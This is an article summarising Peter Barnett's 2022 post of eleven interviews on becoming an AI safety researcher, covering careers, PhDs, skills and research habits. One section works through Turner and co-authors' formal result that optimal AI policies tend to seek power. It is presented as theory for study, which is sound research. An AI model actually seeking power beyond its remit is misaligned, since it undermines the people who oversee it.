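# Peter Barnett's "How to become an AI safety researcher" (2022): eleven interviews about entering the field

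## How the post was made and who was interviewed

*How to become an AI safety researcher* is a post by Peter Barnett about his conversations with eleven people who worked in or near AI safety. He published it on 12 April 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He also posted it on LessWrong, which shares many of the Forum's readers. The post first describes general patterns in what the eleven had studied and read, and in which skills they thought a newcomer should build. It then gives a short career history of each person, usually in one paragraph.

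### The field in 2022

Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, as distinct from policy or strategy work. Much of it is motivated by concern about misalignment, the possibility that a system will pursue goals its makers do not want. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, places most of this research on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment with current models, for example by designing and running tests for dangerous behaviour, which takes a lot of programming. Theorists reason about systems that do not exist yet and look for properties that a safe algorithm should have. Many of them spend their days proving theorems or building mathematical frameworks. The guide also distinguishes research leads, who propose and direct projects, from research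 contributors, who mainly carry them out.

80,000 Hours estimated that only around 300 people were working in 2022 on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 76 to 536 full-time equivalents.

By September 2025, organisations devoted to technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff. Another 500 or so people worked on policy, governance and advocacy, up from roughly 100 in 2022. These figures leave out researchers, especially in universities, who do similar work under another label. They may also be low for the organisations they cover. For example, they count ten people at one Berkeley centre where a member of staff put the number at about 18. The field is still small compared with the AI industry. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk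 Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies and concluded that the people focused on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

Many of the field's early recruits came from two communities, effective altruism (EA) and the rationality community. People in EA try to find the most effective ways of doing good and act on them, through donations or choice of career. 80,000 Hours grew out of EA. The rationality community formed around LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, which its members call the Sequences. Its stated aim is better reasoning, but its members also discussed risks from AI from early on. Many people belong to both communities.

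Three research organisations also recur in the career histories, mostly because they ran fellowships, internships and workshops for newcomers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, was one of the first groups to take risks from machine intelligence seriously. Its technical work was heavily mathematical and dealt with how an ideal agent should reason and decide, but by 2024 it had shifted its focus to policy and advocacy. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), founded in 2016, is an academic group at UC Berkeley led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at Oxford from 2005 to 2024, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to bring AI risk to a wider public.

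### Where the idea came from

Barnett carried out the interviews as part of a project at Nonlinear. EA Forum's *Nonlinear* describes it as an organisation that aims to research, fund and seed AI safety interventions. By December 2023 it had received nearly $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $250,000 from the Future Fund. Kat Woods and Aaron Bergman helped edit the post. Woods was on Nonlinear's founding team and, according to *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund* (2021), had previously co-founded several charities, including an incubator for new charities. Barnett's post therefore came from inside the field and from an organisation that wanted the field to grow, which is no reason to distrust what it reports. But its purpose was to help people get in, so a reader wondering whether to try at all would want other sources as well.

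Barnett modelled the post on *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast episode that 80,000 Hours released on 2 November 2018. He admired its personal stories and advice and wanted to do the same with a larger sample. The episode featured two machine learning engineers, Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler. Ziegler had dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford, prepared for about six weeks for an interview at OpenAI, and got the job. He thought many other people could move just as fast. In its description of the episode, 80,000 Hours pointed out that the PhD might have taken six years. Olsson had also worked at OpenAI, and had left a PhD in computational neuroscience to become a research engineer at Google Brain.

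Olsson and Ziegler were engineers who had left doctorates, and their podcast episode made a case for doing so. Most of Barnett's eleven interviewees were researchers, and six were partway through a PhD. Podcast listeners hear the guests at length in their own words, whereas Barnett's post summarizes what his interviewees told him.

Barnett was himself new to the field at the time. He has a master's degree in physics from the University of Otago in New Zealand and has published research in quantum optics and quantum fluids, according to MIRI's staff profile, *Peter Barnett*. In 2022 he joined the first cohort of MATS, a mentorship programme for new AI safety researchers, where he worked with the researcher Leo Gao, according to MATS's *Peter Barnett*. At CHAI he worked on reward learning, in which a system infers what people want from their choices or feedback rather than relying on a hand-written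 goal. 80,000 Hours lists one paper from this work, on learning from several human teachers at once, as an example of theoretical safety research.

In December 2022, eight months after the post, Barnett joined MIRI, where he worked briefly on technical alignment before becoming a founding researcher of its Technical Governance Team. His work since then has included the uses and limits of AI evaluations (tests of what a model can do, or is inclined to do) and plans for governments and companies to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. In April 2022 he was asking people a few years ahead of him how they had entered the field, which probably explains why the post is so practical, down to the names of software libraries.

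### The eleven interviewees

These were their positions when Barnett wrote:

- John Wentworth: independent researcher on alignment and the theory of agency.
- Alex Turner: finishing a PhD, after switching its whole focus to AI safety.
- Vael Gates: postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, on projects between AI safety and social science, with community building on the side.
- Justin Shovelain: strategy researcher at Convergence, an organisation he had co-founded.
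- William Saunders: member of OpenAI's alignment team.
- Ondrej Bajgar: PhD student in machine learning at Oxford.
- Dan Hendrycks: PhD student in computer science at UC Berkeley.
- Ethan Perez: finishing a PhD at New York University.
- Stephen Casper: PhD student at MIT.
- Scott Emmons: PhD student at UC Berkeley.
- Ramana Kumar: alignment researcher at DeepMind.

Barnett introduces all eleven interviewees as AI safety researchers, but the description does not fit two of them. Gates told him that they should not count as a researcher, and expected to contribute through community building. Shovelain started in technical research but had since moved to strategy. The other nine were in technical work, and made up about 3% of the field if 80,000 Hours' estimate of 300 people was right.

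Independent researchers, who are uncommon in most sciences, are self-employed, as Wentworth explains in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, an essay to which Barnett refers his readers. Wentworth set his own agenda, lived on grants rather than a university or company salary, and expected to make about $90,000 that year. He published most of his work on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. A grant application took him about a day to write, and he usually got an answer within a month or so.

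Barnett says he sought out people from a variety of organisations, roles and subfields, and the list partly reflects this. Wentworth worked on the mathematics of abstraction, and Hendrycks measured how reliable deep learning systems are. Saunders had worked on debate and amplification, two proposals for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge unaided. The group varied much less in career stage. Six of the eleven were doctoral students, a seventh was a postdoc, and none were professors. Only Saunders and Kumar worked at companies building frontier AI, and nobody came from Anthropic or from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that did empirical safety work. The students had entered the field recently, so they could remember clearly how they got in and the conditions they described were recent, but they had had little time to find out which of their choices would turn out well.

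### What Barnett disclosed about his method

Near the top of the post, Barnett rightly warns that the interviewees are not a random sample of AI safety researchers and that readers should keep survivorship bias in mind. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing lessons from people who succeeded without looking at others who tried the same thing and failed.

Barnett doesn't say how he chose the eleven interviewees, how many others he approached or whether anybody declined. Several had spent time at MIRI or CHAI, and Barnett moved in the same circles, so he may well have found the interviewees through acquaintances, but that is a guess. If he did, their backgrounds would be more alike than those in the field as a whole, and the patterns he found would partly reflect whom he knew.

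Barnett also does not include his interview questions, which makes his counts hard to interpret. He reports that three people named *Superintelligence* as particularly important in their decision to work on AI safety. If he asked all eleven which books had influenced them, the other eight gave a different answer. But if those three brought the book up unprompted, many more might have named it had he asked. Most of the advice has the same problem. When "many people" recommend reading a paper a day, a reader cannot tell whether the rest disagreed or never discussed it.

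The post includes no transcripts and almost no direct quotations. Barnett attributes a few recommendations by name: Kumar on the range of disciplines a theorist should know, Hendrycks on the value of philosophy, and Turner and Wentworth on writing. He presents most of the rest in his own voice, without indicating whether it came from one interviewee, several, or himself. Gates's correction about their own role suggests that at least one person had some say in how Barnett described them. Barnett does not mention whether the others checked their paragraphs.

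Readers can partly check Barnett's general claims against the career histories. Three of the histories mention *Superintelligence* (Turner's, Casper's and Emmons's), which matches his count. He also says 80,000 Hours influenced three people, but only Perez's and Emmons's histories mention it. He counts three people who dropped out of PhDs, and the histories make this clear for two, Shovelain and Saunders. Readers can't confirm those last two counts from the post, probably because the conversations covered more than he printed.

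Barnett was writing a forum post to help newcomers, so nobody expected him to describe how he recruited people, what he asked and how he turned the answers into themes, as an academic interview study normally would. When a reader suggested a quantitative survey as a follow-up, he agreed that it would be useful, but he had no concrete plans for one and was slightly wary of tiring out AI safety researchers with more surveys.

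## How the eleven entered the field

In *How to become an AI safety researcher*, Barnett reports that all eleven interviewees had studied a technical subject at college, most often computer science or mathematics, and that nearly all had at least started a PhD. All knew EA or the rationality community. Many had also taken part in an early-career programme, such as those MIRI, CHAI and FHI ran. Readers can check most of these patterns against the career histories, though these are short. The table shows how far each person had got with a PhD by April 2022, and which reading and programmes their history mentions.

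| Interviewee | PhD | Reading mentioned | Early-career programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | None mentioned | MIRI's *Embedded Agency* essays | MIRI summer fellowship |
| Turner | In progress | Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction; *Superintelligence* | CHAI internship |
| Gates | Finished | None | None mentioned |
| Shovelain | Left | Yudkowsky and others on a mailing list | Singularity Institute (later MIRI) fellowship |
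| Saunders | Left | Early EA and rationalist writing | MIRI summer fellowship; FHI internship |
| Bajgar | In progress | *The AI Revolution*, an article on the blog Wait But Why | FHI research scholars programme |
| Hendrycks | In progress | Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* | None mentioned |
| Perez | In progress | 80,000 Hours; the paper *AI Safety via Debate* | None mentioned |
| Casper | In progress | *Superintelligence* | CHAI internship |
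| Emmons | In progress | Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics*; *Superintelligence*; 80,000 Hours | None mentioned |
| Kumar | Finished | The Sequences | MIRI workshop |

### Degrees and early research

Barnett names a technical undergraduate subject for seven of the eleven. Five people studied computer science and three studied mathematics, with some overlap, while Casper switched from biology and bioinformatics to statistics and machine learning. Barnett gives only the PhD subject for Turner and Kumar, and no subject for Wentworth. Gates took a master's in psychology before moving to neuroscience, so their background is also technical if the word is read broadly.

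Barnett also says that most of the eleven had done research as undergraduates, usually on something other than AI safety, and that people often called the experience valuable. Casper's is the only history that clearly supports this. He learned what research was like and that he wanted to do more of it. Emmons had worked on network science in high school, and Perez enjoyed his first machine learning project and went on to a PhD. Early research doesn't appear in the other eight histories, though a one-paragraph biography could easily leave it out.

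Later evidence gives the advice some support. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that fellows who arrive with more research experience do much better on average than those with less. Some of that difference may arise because strong students can get research experience more easily, since they are more likely to be given a place on a project.

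### Reading, communities and timing

Nine of the eleven histories include some contact with EA or the rationality community. The exceptions are Bajgar, who came to the subject through a popular blog and then through his job, and Hendrycks, who took up AI at the suggestion of Bastian Stern, who later worked at the EA-aligned funder Open Philanthropy. For most of the nine, the contact came before any work on safety, but Gates met both communities through CHAI after starting a PhD.

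Three interviewees named *Superintelligence* as an influence. Turner was already doing a PhD in artificial intelligence, and the book convinced him that safety was a big problem. Casper changed subjects because of it. Emmons had wanted to do academic research since high school, and the book, along with material from 80,000 Hours, gave him a topic. Shovelain started reading about AI risk in about 2003 and Kumar in about 2008, well before the book came out. The interviewees' choice of book probably matters little for a newcomer, since, as Barnett points out, *Superintelligence* was one of the main books on the subject when they were becoming interested. He suggests Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* or Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* as more recent alternatives.

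Seven of the eleven took a job or started a PhD in something else before they turned to safety, a pattern that Barnett doesn't list. Wentworth spent five years as a data scientist and became interested in the nature of agency during that time, though not at first in connection with AI. He quit his job at a startup in 2018, attended MIRI's summer fellowship, and that autumn got a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, to work on abstraction. Bajgar worked on text understanding at IBM Watson. At the big AI conferences, he gradually became worried that the field was moving fast while few people thought about the long-term effects. Perez moved towards safety over the course of his PhD, particularly after reading *AI Safety via Debate*. Turner, Gates, Saunders and Kumar also had other work first. The other four, Shovelain, Hendrycks, Casper and Emmons, seem to have chosen their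 studies with AI or its risks in mind from early on. Shovelain went furthest, picking his university courses by what he thought would help reduce existential risk.

### What the programmes did for people

Seven of the eleven had attended an early-career programme. Four attended one run by MIRI or its predecessor, two attended one run by CHAI, and two attended one run by FHI, with Saunders attending both MIRI's and FHI's. Of the four who attended none, three (Gates, Hendrycks and Emmons) did their PhDs at UC Berkeley, where CHAI is based, and may have needed a programme less.

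Kumar's history best shows how a programme could lead to a job. He was doing a PhD on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should, when he applied to a MIRI workshop. He made many contacts there and began several collaborations. One was with Benya Fallenstein, who later worked at MIRI, and it received a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. DeepMind was setting up its safety team at about that time and already had Kumar in mind as a possible recruit. He joined in the second round of hiring.

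Employers still hire in much the same way. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that having worked directly with a candidate or heard a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they had to avoid hiring the wrong person. Of the 123 alumni who answered a MATS survey in the third quarter of 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Respondents chose to take part, and MATS believes they were more successful than average.

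### Three routes

Turner was doing a PhD unrelated to safety when he read *Superintelligence* in 2017. The book convinced him, but he still had to find out whether he was suited to the work. He taught himself a lot of mathematics from a study guide published by MIRI and set out to get to know safety researchers. He did most of this before anyone in the field had offered him a position. In 2018 CHAI accepted him as an intern. He moved his whole PhD to safety, changing both his topic and his supervisor.

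Saunders had read EA and rationalist writing as a computer science student, but he worked on other things for several years before entering the field. According to METR's *William Saunders*, he took a master's at the University of Waterloo. He learned some machine learning there and more during a year and a half at Google. He then attended MIRI's summer fellowship, interned at FHI and started a PhD in machine learning, which he left before writing a thesis. Because he had already worked at Google and spent time at MIRI and FHI, two of the field's main research groups, he was taking less of a risk than most people who leave a PhD. He moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on debate and amplification at Ought, a research nonprofit, and later joined OpenAI.

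Gates started a neuroscience PhD at Berkeley in 2016 and came into contact with CHAI through their interest in computational models of cognition. They did one technical safety project, but their main research, according to Stanford FSI's *Vael Gates*, was on how people collaborate. They wanted to bring social science to AI safety, but hardly any jobs combined the two, so they decided to "make up a job". As a postdoc at Stanford, they interviewed AI researchers about their views on AI and its future. Barnett doesn't explain how Gates got funding for this work, which is what anyone hoping to follow them would most need to know.

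### How many had PhDs

Barnett repeats a joke that the qualification for working on AI safety is to have dropped out of a PhD. He counts three dropouts among his interviewees and says that almost everyone else was doing a PhD or had completed one. The interviewees' histories include six PhDs in progress, two completed and two abandoned, so at least ten of the eleven had started one. Only Wentworth is unaccounted for. If he was the third dropout, all the others were doing or had completed a PhD, and Barnett didn't need to write "almost". If he wasn't, either another interviewee had abandoned an earlier PhD or Barnett miscounted.

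Two commenters on *How to become an AI safety researcher* gave figures from other organisations. One worked at Anthropic and had looked into the backgrounds of its technical staff some time earlier. Twelve of the 24 had PhDs: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. Most of the others had degrees in computer science, physics, mathematics, engineering or biology, and one had a GED, the American equivalent of a high-school diploma. Nobody had a PhD in machine learning, although Anthropic had since hired two people who did. The commenter thought Anthropic was unusual, but representative of a shift in the field towards empirical work.

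The other commenter used staff pages and LinkedIn profiles to work out what proportion of research staff had at least started a PhD. It was 1/8 at Redwood Research (excluding recent hires), 5/11 at MIRI and 1/2 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which did theoretical work. If these fractions are head counts, the total is seven people out of 21. The commenter acknowledged that these organisations might have unusually few people with PhDs, but wanted to show that a PhD was far from universal.

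A third of the staff at Redwood, MIRI and ARC had started a PhD, compared with at least ten of Barnett's eleven interviewees, a large gap even for such small groups. But only two of the eleven, Gates and Kumar, had finished, so PhD holders were more common at Anthropic than among the interviewees. The Anthropic figures are therefore weak evidence that safety researchers can do without a PhD, but much better evidence that the PhD can be in another subject, such as physics.

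### Research leads and research contributors

Much of the gap with Redwood probably comes from the kind of job people were doing. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, a 2022 guide that draws heavily on career advice by the researcher Rohin Shah, also separates research leads from the contributors who carry out their projects. Leads tended to have PhDs, even at organisations that did not require one. DeepMind required a PhD for research scientists, whom it expected to lead projects. It did not require one for research engineers, who could lead a project if they persuaded their manager and colleagues that it was worthwhile. Anthropic, by contrast, gave everyone the same title, "Member of Technical Staff".

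A contributor to empirical work needed to be a strong programmer, but could show this without a degree. DeepMind's rough test for a research engineer was whether the applicant could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Staff counts at organisations such as Redwood include both leads and contributors, but Barnett's sample leaned towards leads, since the PhD students were learning to run their own research and Wentworth already did. One reader reasonably asked Barnett whether his advice also applied to aspiring machine learning engineers or research engineers.

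The distinction doesn't explain the MIRI figure as well. MIRI did theoretical work, and in May 2022 the guide's author knew of no theoretical contributor jobs outside ARC, so the six MIRI researchers who had never started a PhD were presumably working on problems they had chosen themselves. The author could also name ten people without PhDs who were working as research leads and clearly deserved funding, but thought it plausible that several of them would be doing much better work in five years if they got a PhD instead.

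### For and against a PhD

The main argument for a PhD is that it teaches people how to choose and carry out research. According to *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, practising in a good environment with a great researcher as mentor matters most for becoming a good research lead. People most often get this practice in a PhD, though sometimes in industry. A research engineer can gradually become a lead, but has less time for research than a PhD student. A PhD also gave people access to jobs that engineering experience did not, such as research scientist posts at DeepMind and Google Brain.

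The commenter who had compared the three organisations listed safety researchers' objections to doing a PhD. It takes years, gives students little feedback on what helps with safety, and rewards them for less relevant work. The 2022 guide adds that students can get stuck with a topic they no longer believe in, that some become miserable and burn out, and that academia is generally a poor place to learn machine learning engineering. An engineer would also probably earn more than $100,000 a year. Getting into a PhD was also hard. A decent chance at one of the top 20 machine learning programmes took, very roughly, a first-author workshop paper and a place as about third author on a major conference paper.

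Most of the disagreement is about how well a PhD trains the judgement that safety research requires. It also depends on how soon people expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. If AGI were five years away, a new PhD student would probably do nothing useful in time, but if it were fifteen years away, the delay would matter much less. Barnett's histories don't settle the disagreement, because none of them shows what the same person would have done without a PhD. At least some people could avoid getting stuck, since Turner changed both topic and supervisor, and Perez came to safety during his PhD.

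### More recent figures

How common PhDs appear to be still depends on who is surveyed. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, of whom 44% had a PhD and another 24% were working on one. They recruited mainly through an academic conference and sought people with at least one published paper or a senior position. Of the sample, 71% worked or studied in academia, and only 32 people did mainly technical research. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how many people in technical safety have a PhD, and the true share is probably lower.

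The figures from MATS are lower, as one would expect from a programme for newcomers. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that about 15% of fellows already had a PhD, 20% were undergraduates or had no degree, and the median fellow was 27. In an earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 20% of alumni had a PhD, 40% had stopped at a master's and 40% at a bachelor's degree. MATS fellows make up a good part of the field's recent recruits. MATS has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021, and says that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security.

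MATS applicants may have become more academic, but the figures are too inconsistent to rely on. A table in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows the share with doctoral-level education rising from 20% in the sixth cohort to 28% in the ninth, but the accompanying text describes the opposite trend, and the percentages for the tenth cohort add up to only 75%.

AI has complicated the choice between leading research and contributing to it. Technical organisations told Teichman at MATS that they mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, which is close to the contributor's role. But most expected people who open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experimental work. That strengthens the case for whatever training prepares people well to lead research, but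 it also makes a PhD of about five years look slow. Kidd still thought that staying in academia and getting a PhD was a strong option for many people, while others might do better to found a company.

### Where they went next

Several of the interviewees have changed jobs since 2022, and at least two of the PhD students now have jobs that usually follow a PhD. Turner is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to MATS's *Alex Turner*. Casper is an assistant professor at the Harvard Kennedy School and works on AI safeguards, incidents and governance, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Stephen Casper*. He has also been a resident at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models. Turner and Casper, who both entered the field through programmes similar to MATS, have since mentored researchers there. In January 2026 Kidd told The Cognitive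 Revolution that Perez was a mentor there too, in connection with the programme's large Anthropic group.

Saunders stayed at OpenAI until 15 February 2024. By his own account in *William Saunders*, he worked on using language models to spot mistakes in other models' output, and later managed a team of four that tried to understand what goes on inside language models. He then joined METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, and has since left.

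Gates moved away from research, as they had told Barnett they would. They founded Arkose, a nonprofit that supported machine learning researchers interested in safety, and then became head of content at the safety organisation FAR.AI (*Vael Gates*, FAR.AI staff profile). In January 2026 they founded Humans in Control, which campaigns for AI safeguards among American voters of both parties. Jon Warnow succeeded them as executive director on 10 August (Humans in Control, 2026).

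## The skills the researchers recommended

Besides career histories, *How to become an AI safety researcher* contains advice on what newcomers should learn. Barnett divides it into technical skills, mostly programming and mathematics, and general research skills, such as choosing a problem and writing well. Much of the technical advice depends on whether a newcomer wants to run experiments or work on theory.

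### Mathematics, programming and machine learning

Barnett thinks everyone should be very comfortable with linear algebra, probability and calculus. Neural networks use all three. A network multiplies vectors by matrices, training uses derivatives to adjust the numbers in those matrices, and a language model produces probabilities for the next word. Newcomers also need basic programming and at least one course in machine learning or deep learning. A general "AI" course matters less, because many still focus on older methods that don't learn from data. Even people in strategy or field-building need a good grasp of the concepts, especially if they talk to technical researchers.

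Anyone who wants to run experiments should be able to train a model and work out why training fails. They should understand their algorithms and know the effects of the important hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, was still a large part of safety research in 2022. Most projects used an existing implementation, so Barnett didn't think people had to write a whole algorithm themselves, but they had to understand it well enough to change it.

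Almost all of this work was in Python, usually with the PyTorch library. Barnett also lists numpy, pandas and matplotlib for handling and plotting data, and Hugging Face's Transformers library for language models. He recommends web development with TypeScript and React as well, which is useful because safety research on language models often needs websites to collect data from people.

Theorists need fewer of these tools, though they still need to program. They need to know more mathematics, and a fairly broad range of it, because a proof can depend on a fact from an area that seemed unrelated to the problem.

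### Other disciplines

Kumar recommended that people who don't specialise in machine learning combine a strong background in mathematics and computer science with some knowledge of many other fields. He named economics, parts of psychology, dynamical systems, information theory and cybernetics (the study of control and feedback). He also included the philosophy of science, of knowledge, and of meaning and reference, although Barnett notes that this might be a minority view. The hope is that these fields contain clues to a theory of agency or of control, which AI safety doesn't yet have. Kumar also wanted technical researchers to know something about how powerful AI might be developed and deployed, and about what would be good for society, since many have little experience of either subject.

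Hendrycks also stressed philosophy, because it helps researchers turn philosophical ideas into formal technical work. He advised studying it as an undergraduate because the courses involve a lot of discussion, which online courses mostly can't offer. He also listed complex systems, economics, finance (to learn how to make good bets) and business, which becomes more useful as a researcher works with more people.

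Nobody could study all of these subjects before starting, and Barnett doesn't rank them or give an example of one leading to a result. The lists are best read as suggestions for what to study on the side.

### Reading papers and doing research

Many interviewees recommended reading at least one paper a day. This keeps researchers up to date, gives them ideas for projects and teaches them to read papers quickly. It is also an easy way to test whether they'd like the job, which involves a lot of reading. Barnett suggests taking organised notes or using Anki, a flashcard program that repeats each card at intervals to help people remember it. He doubts that Anki is worth the effort for someone who only wants a general sense of a field.

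Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who also mentors at MATS, puts much less weight on reading. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda (2025) advises newcomers to the field, which tries to understand what happens inside a model, to spend at most a month on the basics and then learn by doing research. In his experience, academic types often mistakenly read for months before they write any code. He recommends that newcomers spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and take at least an hour after each one to work out what went wrong and what they'd do differently. They find out what they don't know by doing a project, so they read with more purpose.

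Barnett also tells people to do research early, so the disagreement is mostly about the order. But a student with ten free hours a week can't read a paper a day and also finish a project. For experimental work, Nanda's order is probably better. He argues for it partly because interpretability needs little computing power and gives quick feedback. A theorist often has no quick experiment to run, so might reasonably read more first.

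### Research taste

Barnett defines research taste as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing, though he admits that the concept is hard to pin down. Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), which Barnett links to, defines it similarly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Nanda's *My research process* uses the term more broadly, to include a sense of which experiment will be most informative, whether a surprising result is an insight or an artefact, and how to design an experiment that distinguishes between two hypotheses.

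According to Barnett, people often develop taste through a mentor. They try to absorb how an experienced researcher thinks, and later become more independent. He also recommends:

- doing research, and noticing which ideas lead to good results;
- setting aside time for brainstorming, perhaps every day or two;
- predicting where a project will go and where it will get stuck;
- reading about how people in other fields decide what to work on;
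- asking which safety problems will disappear as AI develops, and which will get bigger.

All of this takes time, because a researcher may not find out for months whether an idea was good. *A model of research skill*, which also draws on interviews with successful researchers, suggests that research is harder to learn than programming because it gives worse feedback. Nanda concludes that beginners should mostly ignore taste at first. They can extend a published paper or take a problem from a mentor, and practise skills with faster feedback, such as running and interpreting experiments.

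Barnett also encourages newcomers to trust their own ideas. The field was small and new enough that people with some background often had something valuable to add, and they didn't need anybody's permission to work on it. Some people thought a shortage of good ideas was severely holding the field back. This advice is hard to follow while also trying to think like a mentor, and Nanda warns that novices often become confident about a research direction well before they can recognise a bad one. He doesn't think being wrong once or twice does much harm, particularly in a short project, but the mistake is much more serious for somebody who builds a PhD around the idea.

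### Working in a pre-paradigmatic field

Researchers often describe AI safety as pre-paradigmatic, meaning it lacks agreed frameworks, methods or facts. In 2022 this was truer of theory than of areas close to mainstream machine learning, such as robustness. A theorist could work on a very hard problem for a long time with little sign of whether they were making progress. Barnett warns that people in this position can switch without noticing from the important problem to an easier one that looks similar but isn't useful.

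He advises researchers who are stuck to look for the smallest thing that still confuses them and try to understand it. They should come up with lots of examples and work out what the good ones have in common, since a theory without examples easily loses touch with reality. The theory should then hold for more than a few hand-picked cases. They should also regularly ask whether the problem still matters, which is easier with a theory of change, an explanation of how their current work would make AI safer.

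The smallest confusing piece may be the easier problem that Barnett warns about. He recommends switching between making progress on a problem and checking that it is the right problem, but doesn't suggest how often. For experiments, Nanda suggests trying another approach after two hours without learning anything, and feeling free to change problems after two or three dead ends. A theorist who followed that rule would give up on nearly every difficult problem.

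Barnett recommends mathematics for making vague ideas precise, but warns that demanding mathematics is satisfying in itself and can feel like progress when it isn't. He also warns that people who reason abstractly about machine learning algorithms without running experiments can end up pursuing directions that aren't useful.

### Does studying mathematics teach formalisation?

Formalisation means turning an informal idea into mathematics or code precise enough to test. Barnett recommends it even for mostly experimental projects. It forces researchers to define their terms, and if they can write an intuition as code, they can run it to find out whether they were right. He also claims that studying mathematics helps build this skill.

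A commenter was surprised by that claim. In their experience, mathematics students receive formal definitions and derive conclusions from them, which seemed poor practice for coming up with definitions. Barnett replied that a student of linear algebra may have a feeling about a property of a matrix and then has to show it mathematically. He gave the definition of "power" in Turner's work as a more relevant example. The commenter accepted it as a good example of formalisation but not of studying mathematics. They thought turning a proof idea into a proof was a different skill from choosing definitions to capture a piece of reality. Practising proofs might help with choosing definitions, but they suspected it didn't.

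Turner's definition is worth working through, because it involved both kinds of thinking. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and four co-authors start from the informal idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They consider an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number, and they average over many possible goals:

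POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most total reward the agent could collect for the goal R, starting from state s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and E is the average over goals.

Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state has a power of 1/2, the average reward there. An agent with more options should have more power, and one that can choose among three such states, and stay in the best one, has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three random numbers.

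Part of the formula is careful mathematics. It subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't affect that reward. It multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1. Someone with a lot of mathematical training would be more likely to notice both problems, which supports Barnett. But the decision to average over goals came from thinking about what power is. One could instead count the states an agent can reach, or measure how strongly its actions influence later events. No proof shows which of these measures best captures what worries people about AI.

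Mathematics helps again once somebody has proposed a definition, because researchers can try it on small cases and work out what follows from it. Turner and his co-authors proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to seek power. It is an empirical question whether this applies to a trained AI system, which may be far from optimal and doesn't get its goals at random. So the commenter seems to be right that proofs give little practice in choosing a definition, and Barnett is right that mathematical training helps people repair and test one.

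When asked for other ways to learn the skill, the commenter tentatively suggested economic modelling, though they had never done it. A participant in the thread also proposed that someone compile exercises in formalising intuitions.

### Writing up the work

Barnett recommends that newcomers and independent researchers finish every project with something other people can see, such as a blog post, a usable code repository or a research proposal, so that they build a portfolio. Academics need this advice less because they have to publish anyway. Nanda treats public write-ups of the first small projects as optional because he wants beginners to concentrate on learning. Someone who needs a job or grant soon has more reason to follow Barnett.

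Barnett also recommends writing well, which he thinks is an easy way for researchers to increase their impact, since so many academic papers are unpleasant to read. He advises them to keep a particular reader in mind, give plenty of examples and learn to draw clear diagrams. Turner recommended Steven Pinker's *The Sense of Style*, and Wentworth recommended writing a lot. Newcomers can also explain other people's ideas, some of which had no clear write-up in 2022. This improves their own understanding and helps them join the research community.

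### What AI agents have changed

When Barnett wrote the post, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, researchers still wrote most of their code themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the company's own measurements of how far that has changed. In October 2026, its agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed what they delegated during those months, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task. The agents' abilities were also uneven. They failed on 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, or running a trained model, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79%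 of training-run checks* (2026).

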